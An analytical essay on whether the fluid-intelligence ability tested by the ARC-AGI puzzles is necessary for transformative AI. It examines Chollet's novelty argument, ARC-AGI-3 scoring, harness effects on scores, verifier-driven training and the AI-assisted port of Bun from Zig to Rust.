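# Is abstract puzzle-solving necessary for transformative AI?

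## What the puzzles test and what counts as transformative AI

In an abstraction puzzle, the solver must infer an unstated rule from a few examples, or from interaction, using almost no learned knowledge. The best-known abstraction puzzles for AI systems are the ARC-AGI benchmarks (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the original set in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two successors. Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems for which one has no learned method, as opposed to crystallized intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and practised skill.

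Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some researchers hold the necessity claim, which is that AI cannot become transformative without the ability used to solve abstraction puzzles. ARC Prize made a version of this claim in its 2024 launch announcement, writing that without the capacity to generalize, AI "will forever be rate-limited by the human general intelligence in the loop". Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on what the puzzles measure and how large a change must be to count as transformative.

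### One puzzle from examples to answer

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a very small puzzle. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is the empty background. A slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

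Every input has one coloured cell and three empty ones, and every output is a full grid of that colour. The rule seems to be "fill the grid with the colour present", so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8.

But the examples also fit the rule "fill the grid with whatever colour appears in the left column", because the coloured cell is in the left column in all three. This second rule fails on the test grid, where the left column is empty. The solver has to prefer the simpler first rule, although nothing in the examples indicates this. Remembering past cases wouldn't help much either, because colour 8 and the bottom-right position first appear in the test.

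The solver must produce the whole output grid, with the right shape and the right colour in every cell. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the solver submits two guesses per test grid and scores 1 if either matches exactly, otherwise 0. On a full-size grid of 30 by 30 cells, a guess with one wrong cell out of 900 counts as wrong. The final score is the average over test grids.

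### How the three generations differ

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles in this format, with up to ten colours. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists the prior knowledge a solver needs: object persistence, basic counting, symmetry, connectedness and a few other concepts that people are born with or learn very early. Knowing a language or facts about the world gives no advantage.

Brute force could solve many of the benchmark's tasks, which was a serious weakness. The best single entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but between them, that year's entries solved 49%. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the successful entries mostly used brute-force program search, in which software tries combinations of stored operations (rotate, mirror, recolour) until one fits the examples. This method uses a lot of computing and little abstraction. It worked as well as it did partly because the tasks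 are shallow. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, says most of them take one or two reasoning steps.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same grid format with harder rules. Its designers removed the evaluation tasks that entrants had solved in 2020 and wrote new ones that combine several ideas. One task requires cropping the grid to a framed area, rescaling the coloured objects and fitting each into the hole of the same shape. In another, shapes stack up on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. In a third, small rectangles with holes in them form a key for colouring other shapes according to how many holes they have. People need a few minutes for such a task (2.7 on average in the ARC-AGI-2 paper, about five in a later ARC Prize paper), compared with roughly 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1. Exhaustive search could still solve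 these tasks given unlimited resources, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists the cost of a run beside its score.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, drops the worked examples. It consists of 135 small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) includes the model's full instructions, which amount to "you are playing a game, try to win" and a note on how to reply. An easy opening level lets the player discover the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them.

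In grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, the solver has all the evidence and only needs to find the rule. A player of ARC-AGI-3 also has to gather the evidence, work out the goal, remember earlier moves and plan. A poor result on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore harder to interpret as evidence about abstraction than a poor result on ARC-AGI-2, because the model may have failed to infer the rule, or it may have explored badly or forgotten earlier moves.

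Scoring changed as well. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions the AI system needs compared with a person playing for the first time. For each level the system completes, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $h$ is the number of actions the median human needed and $a$ is the number the AI system took. (The formula printed in the paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%. The paper's own text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%.) If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system also takes 10, it gets 100%. With 20 actions it gets 25%, and with 100 actions it gets $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. The squaring is there to punish systems that blunder through a level by trying everything. That last case is only an illustration of the formula, since the paper also has official runs stop at five times the human count.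 A system on course for 100 actions would be cut off at 50 and get nothing.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game of five levels, each level's weight equals its number, so the weights add up to 15. A system that finishes the first four levels with twice the human number of actions and never finishes the fifth earns 25% on levels that carry 10/15 of the weight, or about 17% for the game. If it played those four levels perfectly, it would score 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

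At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of about ten players. ARC Prize switched to the median player in April 2026 because its staff had noticed that one lucky run could set an unreasonably tight standard, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The same update raised the limit per level from 100% to 115%. Together, the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

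The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* rightly warned at the launch that ARC-AGI-3 scores can't be compared with those from the earlier benchmarks. A system that scores 50% on ARC-AGI-2 got half of the test grids right. A system could score 50% on ARC-AGI-3 by beating every level of every game while using 41% more moves than the median person on each one, or by playing as efficiently as people but getting stuck in the later levels.

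### What counts as transformative, and what counts as AGI

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the definition that most later writers start from: AI that sets off a transition at least as big as the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. He knew that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed version that a system can satisfy in any of several ways:

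- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, for example in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The bar for transformative AI is very high. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky was writing, later complained that most people who encountered the definition imagined something far smaller. It charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those during the Black Death and both world wars.

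Economic growth is the obvious way to measure this. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) plots world output over about four thousand years and shows a sharp change of slope at the industrial revolution, which economic historians commonly treat as the start of self-sustaining, accelerating growth. The four definitions of transformative AI collected in the paper distinguish between sizes of change, but none specifies a growth rate. Nuclear weapons drastically and permanently changed one domain, electricity spread through the whole economy, and the industrial revolution did more than either. Karnofsky meant change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so AI that did for offices what electricity did for factories would be an enormous event but would not meet his standard.

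These definitions of transformative AI all concern its effects, while definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) concern what a system can do. The AGI definitions also differ from one another. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls a near-identical definition a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence, arguing that a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to do any number of tasks well without making it better at learning new ones.

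Some invented systems show how far the definitions come apart:

| System | ARC Prize's AGI | OpenAI's AGI | Karnofsky's transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people in most occupations at similar cost, after huge training for each; slow to learn anything new | No | Yes | Yes, through jobs |
| Learns any skill from as little experience as a person needs, but costs a hundred times a person's wage to run | Yes | No, if it only equals people | Not through jobs, because of the cost |
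| Speeds up one decisive field of science enormously and can do little else | No | No | Yes, if the results change the world enough |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one of two test set-ups. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may one day look back on this model as the moment AGI arrived. The foundation that built the test disagreed, saying it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking, as reported in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A model can score this high on the benchmark's 135 closed games without meeting the definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire.

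Whether the necessity claim is worth arguing about also depends on the definition. If AGI means learning new skills as efficiently as people do, then AGI without that ability is impossible by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition of transformative AI has no such requirement, and Karnofsky explicitly allowed for systems that transform the world despite lacking many human abilities. So "AI cannot be transformative without abstraction" is an empirical claim and could be false.

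### Three readings of the necessity claim

People who say that AI needs to solve these puzzles may mean at least three things, and different evidence counts against each.

Read literally, the claim is that a transformative system must get a high puzzle score. This is the score reading, and one transformative system with a low score would refute it, whatever the reason for the low score. Hardly anyone would defend this reading if pressed, but people implicitly assume it when they quote a leaderboard as proof that AI is going nowhere. There is already good reason to doubt it, because scores can change a lot while the model stays the same. They depend heavily on the harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a minimal harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9%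 with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an obvious interest in explaining away low scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also show a large difference between harnesses.

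The more serious version, the ability reading, is that a transformative system needs the underlying ability in some form, whether or not it shows up on these particular tests. Refuting it would require a transformative system that lacks the ability altogether. The system would have to fail to infer unstated rules across several unrelated tests, in formats it can read properly and with enough memory for the task. That is much harder to establish than a low score. If a defender also answers every success with "then it must have had the ability after all", the claim is again true by definition and nothing could refute it. Someone who holds the ability reading should therefore say in advance which tests would show that the ability is absent.

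Some of the ability behind an AI system's score may come from people. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, scored 0.0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize thinks a good part of the insight came from the people who wrote the harness, and the zero on the second game makes that plausible. If AI transformed the economy in this way, with people supplying the abstractions and machines doing nearly everything else, it could count as transformative under Karnofsky's short definition, since the AI would have precipitated the transition. His detailed definition requires systems that do the science or the jobs unaided, so the same economy would not qualify unless the AI-driven technology itself, such as surveillance, caused the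 change. A person can therefore consistently accept the ability reading under the detailed definition and reject it under the short one.

On the route reading, the ability is necessary for some ways of transforming the world but not for others. For example, it might be necessary for original science but not for taking over existing office work. The reading has no content until someone specifies which routes require the ability. A system without the ability would then refute the reading if it transformed the world by one of those routes. In the example above, a transformation through office work would not refute it. The reading would also be wrong if every route required the ability, because the ability reading would then be correct.

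ARC Prize's current position seems closest to this last reading. *ARC-AGI-3* says it is widely recognized that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy, and it identifies the remaining gap as the efficient adaptation that paradigm-shifting innovation requires. ARC Prize doesn't quite concede that an economy can be transformed without any fluid intelligence, because the paper credits recent reasoning models with a little of it. But this position is much weaker than the 2024 line about AI staying rate-limited forever.

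Astra's near-perfect score is compatible with all three readings, because they claim only that transformative AI requires the ability, and a system could have the ability without being transformative. The informative cases are models that failed the puzzles. These come mainly from 2025 and before, since leading models now pass most of the puzzles.

Those models were useful, but none was transformative, so they are limited as evidence. If the ability reading is true, no transformative system can lack the ability, so one confirmed transformative system without it would refute the reading. A merely useful model could lack the ability whether or not the reading is true, so finding one changes the odds only to the extent that it was more likely under one view than the other. Suppose one would have given a 90% chance of seeing such a model if the ability is unnecessary, and 60% if it is necessary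 (illustrative numbers). Seeing it then multiplies the odds that the ability is unnecessary by 1.5. If such a model writes working software but fails the grids, then writing that software did not require whatever solving the grids requires. Anyone who thinks that discovering drugs or running a company does require it has to explain the difference.

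## The argument that novelty makes abstraction necessary

The best case for the necessity claim starts from the fact that the world changes. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, supplied most of the theory, and in June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, pressed him on what it means for jobs. Put together (the numbering isn't Chollet's), the argument goes like this:

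1. The world keeps changing, so real work keeps producing new situations.
2. Training prepares a system only for situations that resemble its training data, and there are no data about things that haven't happened yet.
3. In a situation unlike its training data, a system succeeds only if it can work out a new method on the spot.
4. Such situations are common enough, or important enough, that a system which fails in them can't do real work on its own.
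5. Abstraction puzzles test the ability to work out a new method on the spot.

So a system without this ability can't transform the economy or science unaided.

The conclusion more or less follows from the steps, and hardly anyone would deny that the world changes. Most of the disagreement is about how often work requires a new method (step 4) and what "new" means, since the word appears or is implied in every step.

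Chollet has defended the link to the puzzles (step 5) in strong terms. In a January 2025 post, reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), he wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 means a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations, while passing it shows only that a system has some fluid intelligence. He was more careful in the 2019 paper, where he listed as a weakness that nobody had established the test's validity, meaning whether scores predict performance at anything outside the test. He also called his claims about what a successful solver could do "highly speculative".

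### How a developer can buy skill

Chollet complains in the paper that AI researchers measure skill at particular tasks and take it for intelligence. For him, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at tasks it didn't know in advance. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

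The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over the possible courses of training. Skill is how well the system's finished program performs. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before training starts. Experience is the useful new information it receives during training. If a fast learner learns everything in the first ten steps of a course and a slow learner needs a hundred, the formula counts ten steps of experience for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one.

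Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the right behaviour in the test departs from the simplest behaviour that worked in training. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". The next point is −0.1 and its label is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. (The paper's wording is the wrong way round here. It describes the share of the solution that training explains, but the formula gives the share that training leaves unexplained.)

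Chollet defines priors, experience and generalization difficulty by the length of the shortest program that would produce a given result. Nobody can compute that exactly, so the formula is a definition and not a practical recipe. Some invented numbers still show how it behaves. Let two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with generalization difficulty 0.5, both starting with priors of 0.1. The quick learner needs 0.8 units of experience and the slow one needs 4.4:

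$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.1 + 0.8} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.1 + 4.4} = 0.1$$

The quick learner is five times as intelligent by this measure, but an employer who looks only at the finished work couldn't tell it from the slow learner. The employer might even prefer the slow learner if it used less computation, time or energy, which the formula leaves out.

Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores situations with the right responses and, for any new input, returns the response for the most similar stored situation. The table barely generalizes, but with enough entries it can master any task for which a developer can generate unlimited data, which Chollet says includes every video game.

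In a 2025 talk, reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet traced the distinction between skill and intelligence to two founders of AI research. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do the tasks that people do, and John McCarthy wanted machines to solve problems they had not been prepared for. Chollet sided with McCarthy, and compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. His view of intelligence is reasonable, but a great deal of an economy's value comes from applying existing skills, and Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is much closer to Minsky's goal.

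*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, disputes his definition of intelligence. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one either. The dispute hardly matters for the necessity claim, which is about what work requires.

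"On the Measure of Intelligence", Chollet's 2019 paper, supports the necessity claim less than one might expect. Chollet notes that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the full range of human reasoning, because chess players use planning, learning and judgment. IBM's Deep Blue then beat the world champion in 1997 with methods that were useful only for similar board games. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. If he is right, a machine without intelligence could in principle do any job that someone can specify in advance. People need fluid intelligence to play chess and Deep Blue did not, so the fact that people need it to write software is not good evidence that machines will.

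So the argument has to rest on real work being hard to specify in advance, and the paper gives reasons to think it is. To produce skill through training data alone, a developer needs examples packed densely across all the situations that can arise. Chollet cites a study in which 30 million driving examples weren't enough to teach a neural network to drive by plain imitation. He also describes OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably, and it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. These 2019 examples show that skill produced this way was brittle and needed huge amounts of training at the time, but not that this must always be so.

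### The 2024 interview on automating jobs

Patel asked for a concrete example of something a programmer at Google does during the day that couldn't come from retrieving a stored template and adapting it. Chollet answered that every day of everyone's life is full of novelty. He gave the interview as an example, since Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before. Patel then asked how one would find out that a remote programmer was really a language model, and Chollet suggested sending it an ARC puzzle. Patel said he meant something that was part of the job. A few minutes later he asked again when the boss would notice, and Chollet said it would probably be on the first day.

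His reason was that programmers were using language models to look up common snippets of code, much as they had used the website Stack Overflow. In his view, the real work is building a mental model of the problem. He said that if language models could write software for problems they had never seen, nobody would need software engineers.

Chollet's "first day" claim may well have been right about the models of 2024. But he never named a task in a programmer's day on which the model would fail. An ARC puzzle isn't one, and saying that programmers deal with novelty all the time repeats step 4 without supporting it. Employers could also spot a model for reasons unrelated to abstraction, for example because it can't remember yesterday's meeting or open the right files, so even if they had all noticed on the first day, we wouldn't have known which ability was missing.

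Patel later asked whether it would still be memorization if a company trained a model on recordings of all remote workers' screens, and the model then replaced those workers and produced trillions of dollars of output. Chollet said it would, and that memorization can automate "almost anything as long as it's a static distribution", meaning that the kinds of situations that come up, and how often they do, stay the same. Patel asked whether most jobs are like that. "Potentially," Chollet said, adding that many things can be automated but that automation isn't intelligence. He said intelligence becomes necessary once a system has to deal with change, novelty and uncertainty.

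He concedes a lot here, because if most jobs are static enough for memorization, a system with almost no fluid intelligence could meet the jobs condition in Karnofsky's detailed definition. It would be unfair to treat "potentially", one word in a long conversation, as a considered estimate. The concession is also hard to reconcile with his insistence fifteen minutes earlier that software development is full of novelty, unless he considers programming atypical. Still, someone who held the ability reading of the necessity claim would have to reject the scenario as impossible, and he did not.

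*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a commentary that mostly agrees with Chollet, notes that he accepts in principle that a memorizing system could be highly skilled and automate many jobs. It says the real disagreement is about how unpredictable the world is, and suggests that Chollet would be far more optimistic about scaling language models if he thought the world were simpler. It also grants that AI could conceivably have transformative effects without meeting any concept of generality.

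### How static does work have to be?

Every job changes somewhat, so the concession would apply to no job if any change were enough to defeat a memorizing system. But developers can retrain their models. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a model can do every task in some job when its training ends, and that each month 1% of the tasks it can still do change in ways its training didn't cover, so it can no longer do them. If nobody retrains it, it can do about 55% of the job after five years. If its developer retrains it fully every six months, it can always do at least 94%. In this example, regular retraining lets the model keep doing most of a constantly changing job without ever adapting on the spot.

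Until the system is retrained, though, someone has to handle the other 6%, and the retraining examples have to come from somewhere. If people do both, the system depends on them for everything new, which was ARC Prize's original complaint about AI being rate-limited by the human in the loop. That dependence would be a nuisance if the 6% were a few odd customer requests, but it could hold up the rest of the work if the 6% included every decision about what to build next.

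Retraining also weakens an argument from evolution that Chollet used in the interview. He said that many insects get by on behaviour hard-coded in their genes, and that evolution would have hard-coded ours too if the human environment had been equally static. In his view, our general intelligence shows that the world is too changeable for that. But the 2019 paper describes evolution as an extremely slow and narrow channel, which can write only long-lasting features of the environment into the genes. A model retrained every few months, with the latest documents included, has less need to learn for itself than an animal whose genes are updated once in thousands of generations.

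Chollet's example of self-driving cars has a similar problem. He said that a car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in New York, or in London, where people drive on the left, because developers have to train it for each environment. This is good evidence that the car isn't intelligent in his sense, but a company can still get cars that drive in each city by paying for the training there. To establish the necessity claim, one would have to show that the economy has too many different environments, or that they change too fast, for anyone to train AI for them all.

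### New to a person or new to the system

When Chollet says that every day is full of novelty, he is talking about what is new to a person. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument need situations that are new to the system. The two can come apart in both directions:

| | Similar cases are common in the training data | Similar cases are missing from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The worker has done it before | Writing a routine database query | Getting round a fault in the firm's own billing software that nobody has written down |
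| The worker has never done it | Using a popular programming library for the first time | Complying with a law passed last week |

A popular library can be new to a programmer but familiar to a language model trained on most of the public text about it. Patel made this point near the start of the interview when he asked why a task must be outside the training data at all if models are trained on nearly everything. Chollet replied that nobody can train on everything because there are infinitely many possible tasks and the world changes daily. That's true, but the infinite number of tasks matters little if the ones employers pay for fall mostly within a small, well-documented subset.

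The billing software is a better example for Chollet than anything he offered. Companies are full of unwritten knowledge, which a new employee picks up from a few remarks and mistakes. A language model can't have learned it from any amount of public text. So "the first day" could plausibly mean that the model would fail at whatever is peculiar to the firm. The argument doesn't settle the empirical question of how often avoiding that failure requires real abstraction, and how often it only requires somebody to write the facts down and give them to the model.

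The 2019 paper makes a related distinction between system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system hasn't met, and developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. Chollet prefers the stricter, developer-aware sense, because otherwise the developers can solve the problem themselves and build the answer in. That is surely the right choice for measuring a machine's intelligence, but an employer has no reason to care whose foresight made the product work. For example, driving on the left is new to a self-driving car trained in California, but its engineers know about it and can prepare the car for it. The necessity claim depends on situations that the developers couldn't have prepared for in time, and there are fewer of those than situations the system hasn't met.

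This argument also risks explaining away every success. Patel pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its enormous training data. He may have been right, but if a successful translation counts as retrieval and a failure on a grid puzzle counts as a lack of intelligence, no result could count against him. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* expresses uncertainty about who won this exchange, and calls it odd that a model could do the translation but not the puzzles.

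Chollet did describe one test that avoids the problem. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. According to Chollet, the language models of the time could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples on the internet, but not an arbitrary shift such as nine. The procedure is the same for any shift, so the failure suggests that the models had memorized particular cases. One could test office work in the same way, by changing details that should not affect the difficulty and checking whether performance drops. In an August 2024 keynote, summarized in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he called much of the apparent progress in models' weak areas superficial and brittle. This kind of test would show whether that is true of a given improvement.

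Chollet also described daily life inconsistently in the interview. He said that every day is full of things people aren't prepared for. Later he said that people already know what to do in most situations, because they have been there before, and need intelligence only when something unexpected happens. The later remark seems closer to the truth, and it makes step 4 a claim about how much rare events matter.

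### The forecast about software engineers

During the same exchange, Patel supposed that all programming and similar remote jobs might be automated within five years. Chollet predicted that in five years there would be more software engineers than in June 2024. The forecast can't be settled until June 2029, and employment figures from 2026 can show at most the trend so far. Chollet also didn't say which country he meant or who counts as a software engineer. Someone who describes a program to an AI agent and checks the result might count under some definitions but not others.

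A correct forecast would support the necessity claim less than it seems to, because the number of engineers can grow whether or not models can handle novelty. If AI doubled each engineer's output, and software became so cheap that customers wanted three times as much of it, employment would rise by half even though AI was doing a large share of the work.

A large fall would be more informative if AI caused it, since Chollet tied the need for engineers to the models' inability to solve new problems. It still wouldn't refute the argument by itself. Programming might be more repetitive than he thought, which would count against step 4 as applied to programmers, or the models might have become better at abstraction, which would be consistent with his argument. To tell which, one would need to know what work the remaining engineers do.

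### Chollet's position in 2026

Chollet once described AI systems as having no fluid intelligence, but by 2026 he thought they had some, though very little. In an interview around the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models have more knowledge than any person but a very low ability to recombine it when they meet something new. He said this was why they were lost in the benchmark's games, whereas "a human is never lost." He also said that even a nearly perfect score wouldn't amount to human-level ability, because the games require only a few minutes of learning in a very simple world, while people keep learning for decades.

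GPT-6 Astra scored highly on those games within six months, so it is hard to argue that the best models can't work out how to play them. Chollet had made an exception for a model trained on millions of similar games. If OpenAI did something like that, Astra's score is another case of skill that comes from extensive training rather than an ability to handle novelty. If not, the argument from novelty may still be sound, but it no longer counts against Astra as it did against the models of 2024.

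Chollet's account of programming seems to have shifted further. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a podcast episode from the end of March, includes a segment on why coding agents suddenly work so well and another on the limits of language models in "non-verifiable domains". According to a summary on Summify, a service that summarizes recordings, he attributes the agents' success to verifiable reward signals such as unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should.

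The explanation fits his 2019 formula very well. A test suite is a verifier, meaning anything that can check an answer and return a signal. With a test suite, a model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass, even if no person has ever written down the solution. The developer can then generate almost unlimited practice and use it to raise the model's skill, as with a video game. This practice may also make models better at working out new methods, in which case their success at coding comes partly from that ability. Their success alone doesn't show whether this is happening.

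Either way, step 2 of the argument needs an amendment. Training can prepare a system for situations that resemble existing data, and also for new ones if something can check its attempts (ARC Prize's own conditions for automation also combine knowledge with checkable results). In 2024, Chollet used software development as his main example of a job too full of novelty to be done by memorization. If verifiers explain why agents can now do much of it, then novelty alone was never the obstacle. The argument is stronger for work whose answers can't be checked easily, such as choosing a company's strategy or deciding which scientific question to spend ten years on, because developers can't generate the experience needed for training and have to wait for real-world results.

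## How AI does valuable work through broad knowledge and checkable results

Verifiers also help to explain AI's work outside programming. ARC Prize (2025), the organization behind the best-known abstract puzzles, wrote in its December 2025 review of that year's competition that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of task, with no new science, if the model has sufficient knowledge coverage and the task provides feedback that can be verified. Sufficient knowledge coverage means that the model's training covers the task's domain well. ARC Prize doesn't list solving unfamiliar puzzles as a condition, so it has described another way for AI to become useful.

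As evidence, ARC Prize pointed to AI systems that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved every problem in a university programming contest and improved on ARC-AGI-2. In all three, people or software can check the answers, and developers have plenty of training material. The cases fit the claim, but three kinds of contest are weak evidence that AI does this "reliably".

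The conditions have also changed slightly between versions. The December version requires coverage in the model, while *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) requires it in the pretraining data. *ARC-AGI-3* later required feedback that measures "exact correctness". A program can pass every test and still be wrong, so few real tasks meet that standard, and the looser December wording fits practice better.

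### From pretraining to a working answer

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and code. In doing so, it learns many partial solutions, such as the usual way to read a date or the usual cause of a certain error message. It may still combine them badly on a particular problem.

Next comes reinforcement learning, the practice against a verifier that helped to explain coding agents. The model attempts a problem many times, and the developer then adjusts it so that whatever it did in the successful attempts becomes more likely. In the ARC-AGI-3 paper, ARC Prize describes a version in which a model repeatedly generates new tasks, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones, for up to millions of tasks. This can strengthen the model's working procedures. For example, if attempts in which the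 model reads the error message before editing the code pass more often, training makes that habit more common.

Reinforcement learning doesn't help much unless pretraining has already given the model some ability to solve the problems. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 10% of attempts, and the developer collects 20 independent attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, so the model usually has a success to learn from. With a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is only 0.2%, so the model would rarely have one, even with a perfect verifier. Partial credit helps, for example for each test a program passes, but the model still has to get somewhere near a solution.

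At run time, the model proposes an answer, tests it and revises it. ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop. The company Poetiq built one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Chollet and colleagues report that it raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. The underlying model didn't change, so the improvement came from the software around it and a lot of extra computing.

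A coding example, simplified from a real bug, shows how the loop works. A programmer wants a function that turns a file's bytes into text, in an encoding that uses two bytes per character. One test requires that four bytes give two characters. The other requires that five bytes also give two characters, with the fifth byte ignored.

1. The model has seen a great many text decoders in training, so it proposes a standard one that treats the bytes as a row of pairs.
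2. The four-byte test passes. The five-byte test crashes, with an error message about a length that doesn't divide into pairs.
3. The model revises the function so that it first rounds the length down to an even number.
4. Both tests pass, and the loop stops.

This took very little abstraction, since the first proposal was routine and the problem was fairly clear from the error message. But without the five-byte test, the loop would have stopped after the first proposal, and the program would have crashed the first time a user opened a file of odd length.

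### What the old code and tests contributed to the Bun port

Something very similar happened in a much larger project. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that makes programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate the whole program into Rust in May 2026. He isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the job.

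Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude running at once. The model use would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. That is about 750 working days, nearly 70 times his 11. Even if his estimate is five times too high, the port with Claude took less than a tenth of the human labour.

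Within a workflow, one copy of Claude wrote code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth fixed them. The first complete translation didn't work at all. Sumner then ran it through the Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflows used as a list of jobs. Bun's own tests came next. Within two days of the first run on the team's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform, and he says nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

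The old code was a nearly complete specification, since Claude could read in each of the 1,448 files what the new version had to do. Sumner had asked for a translation that kept the same architecture, so nobody had to decide what Bun should be for or how its parts should fit together. He had made the first of those decisions in 2021, while writing the initial version, which took him a year.

The tests served as the verifier. On Linux, about 60,000 tests make nearly 1.4 million checks. The team had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, rather than in Zig, so the same tests could check both versions. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. If the tests had been in Zig, someone would have had to translate them too, and a translated test can contain the same misunderstanding as the translated code.

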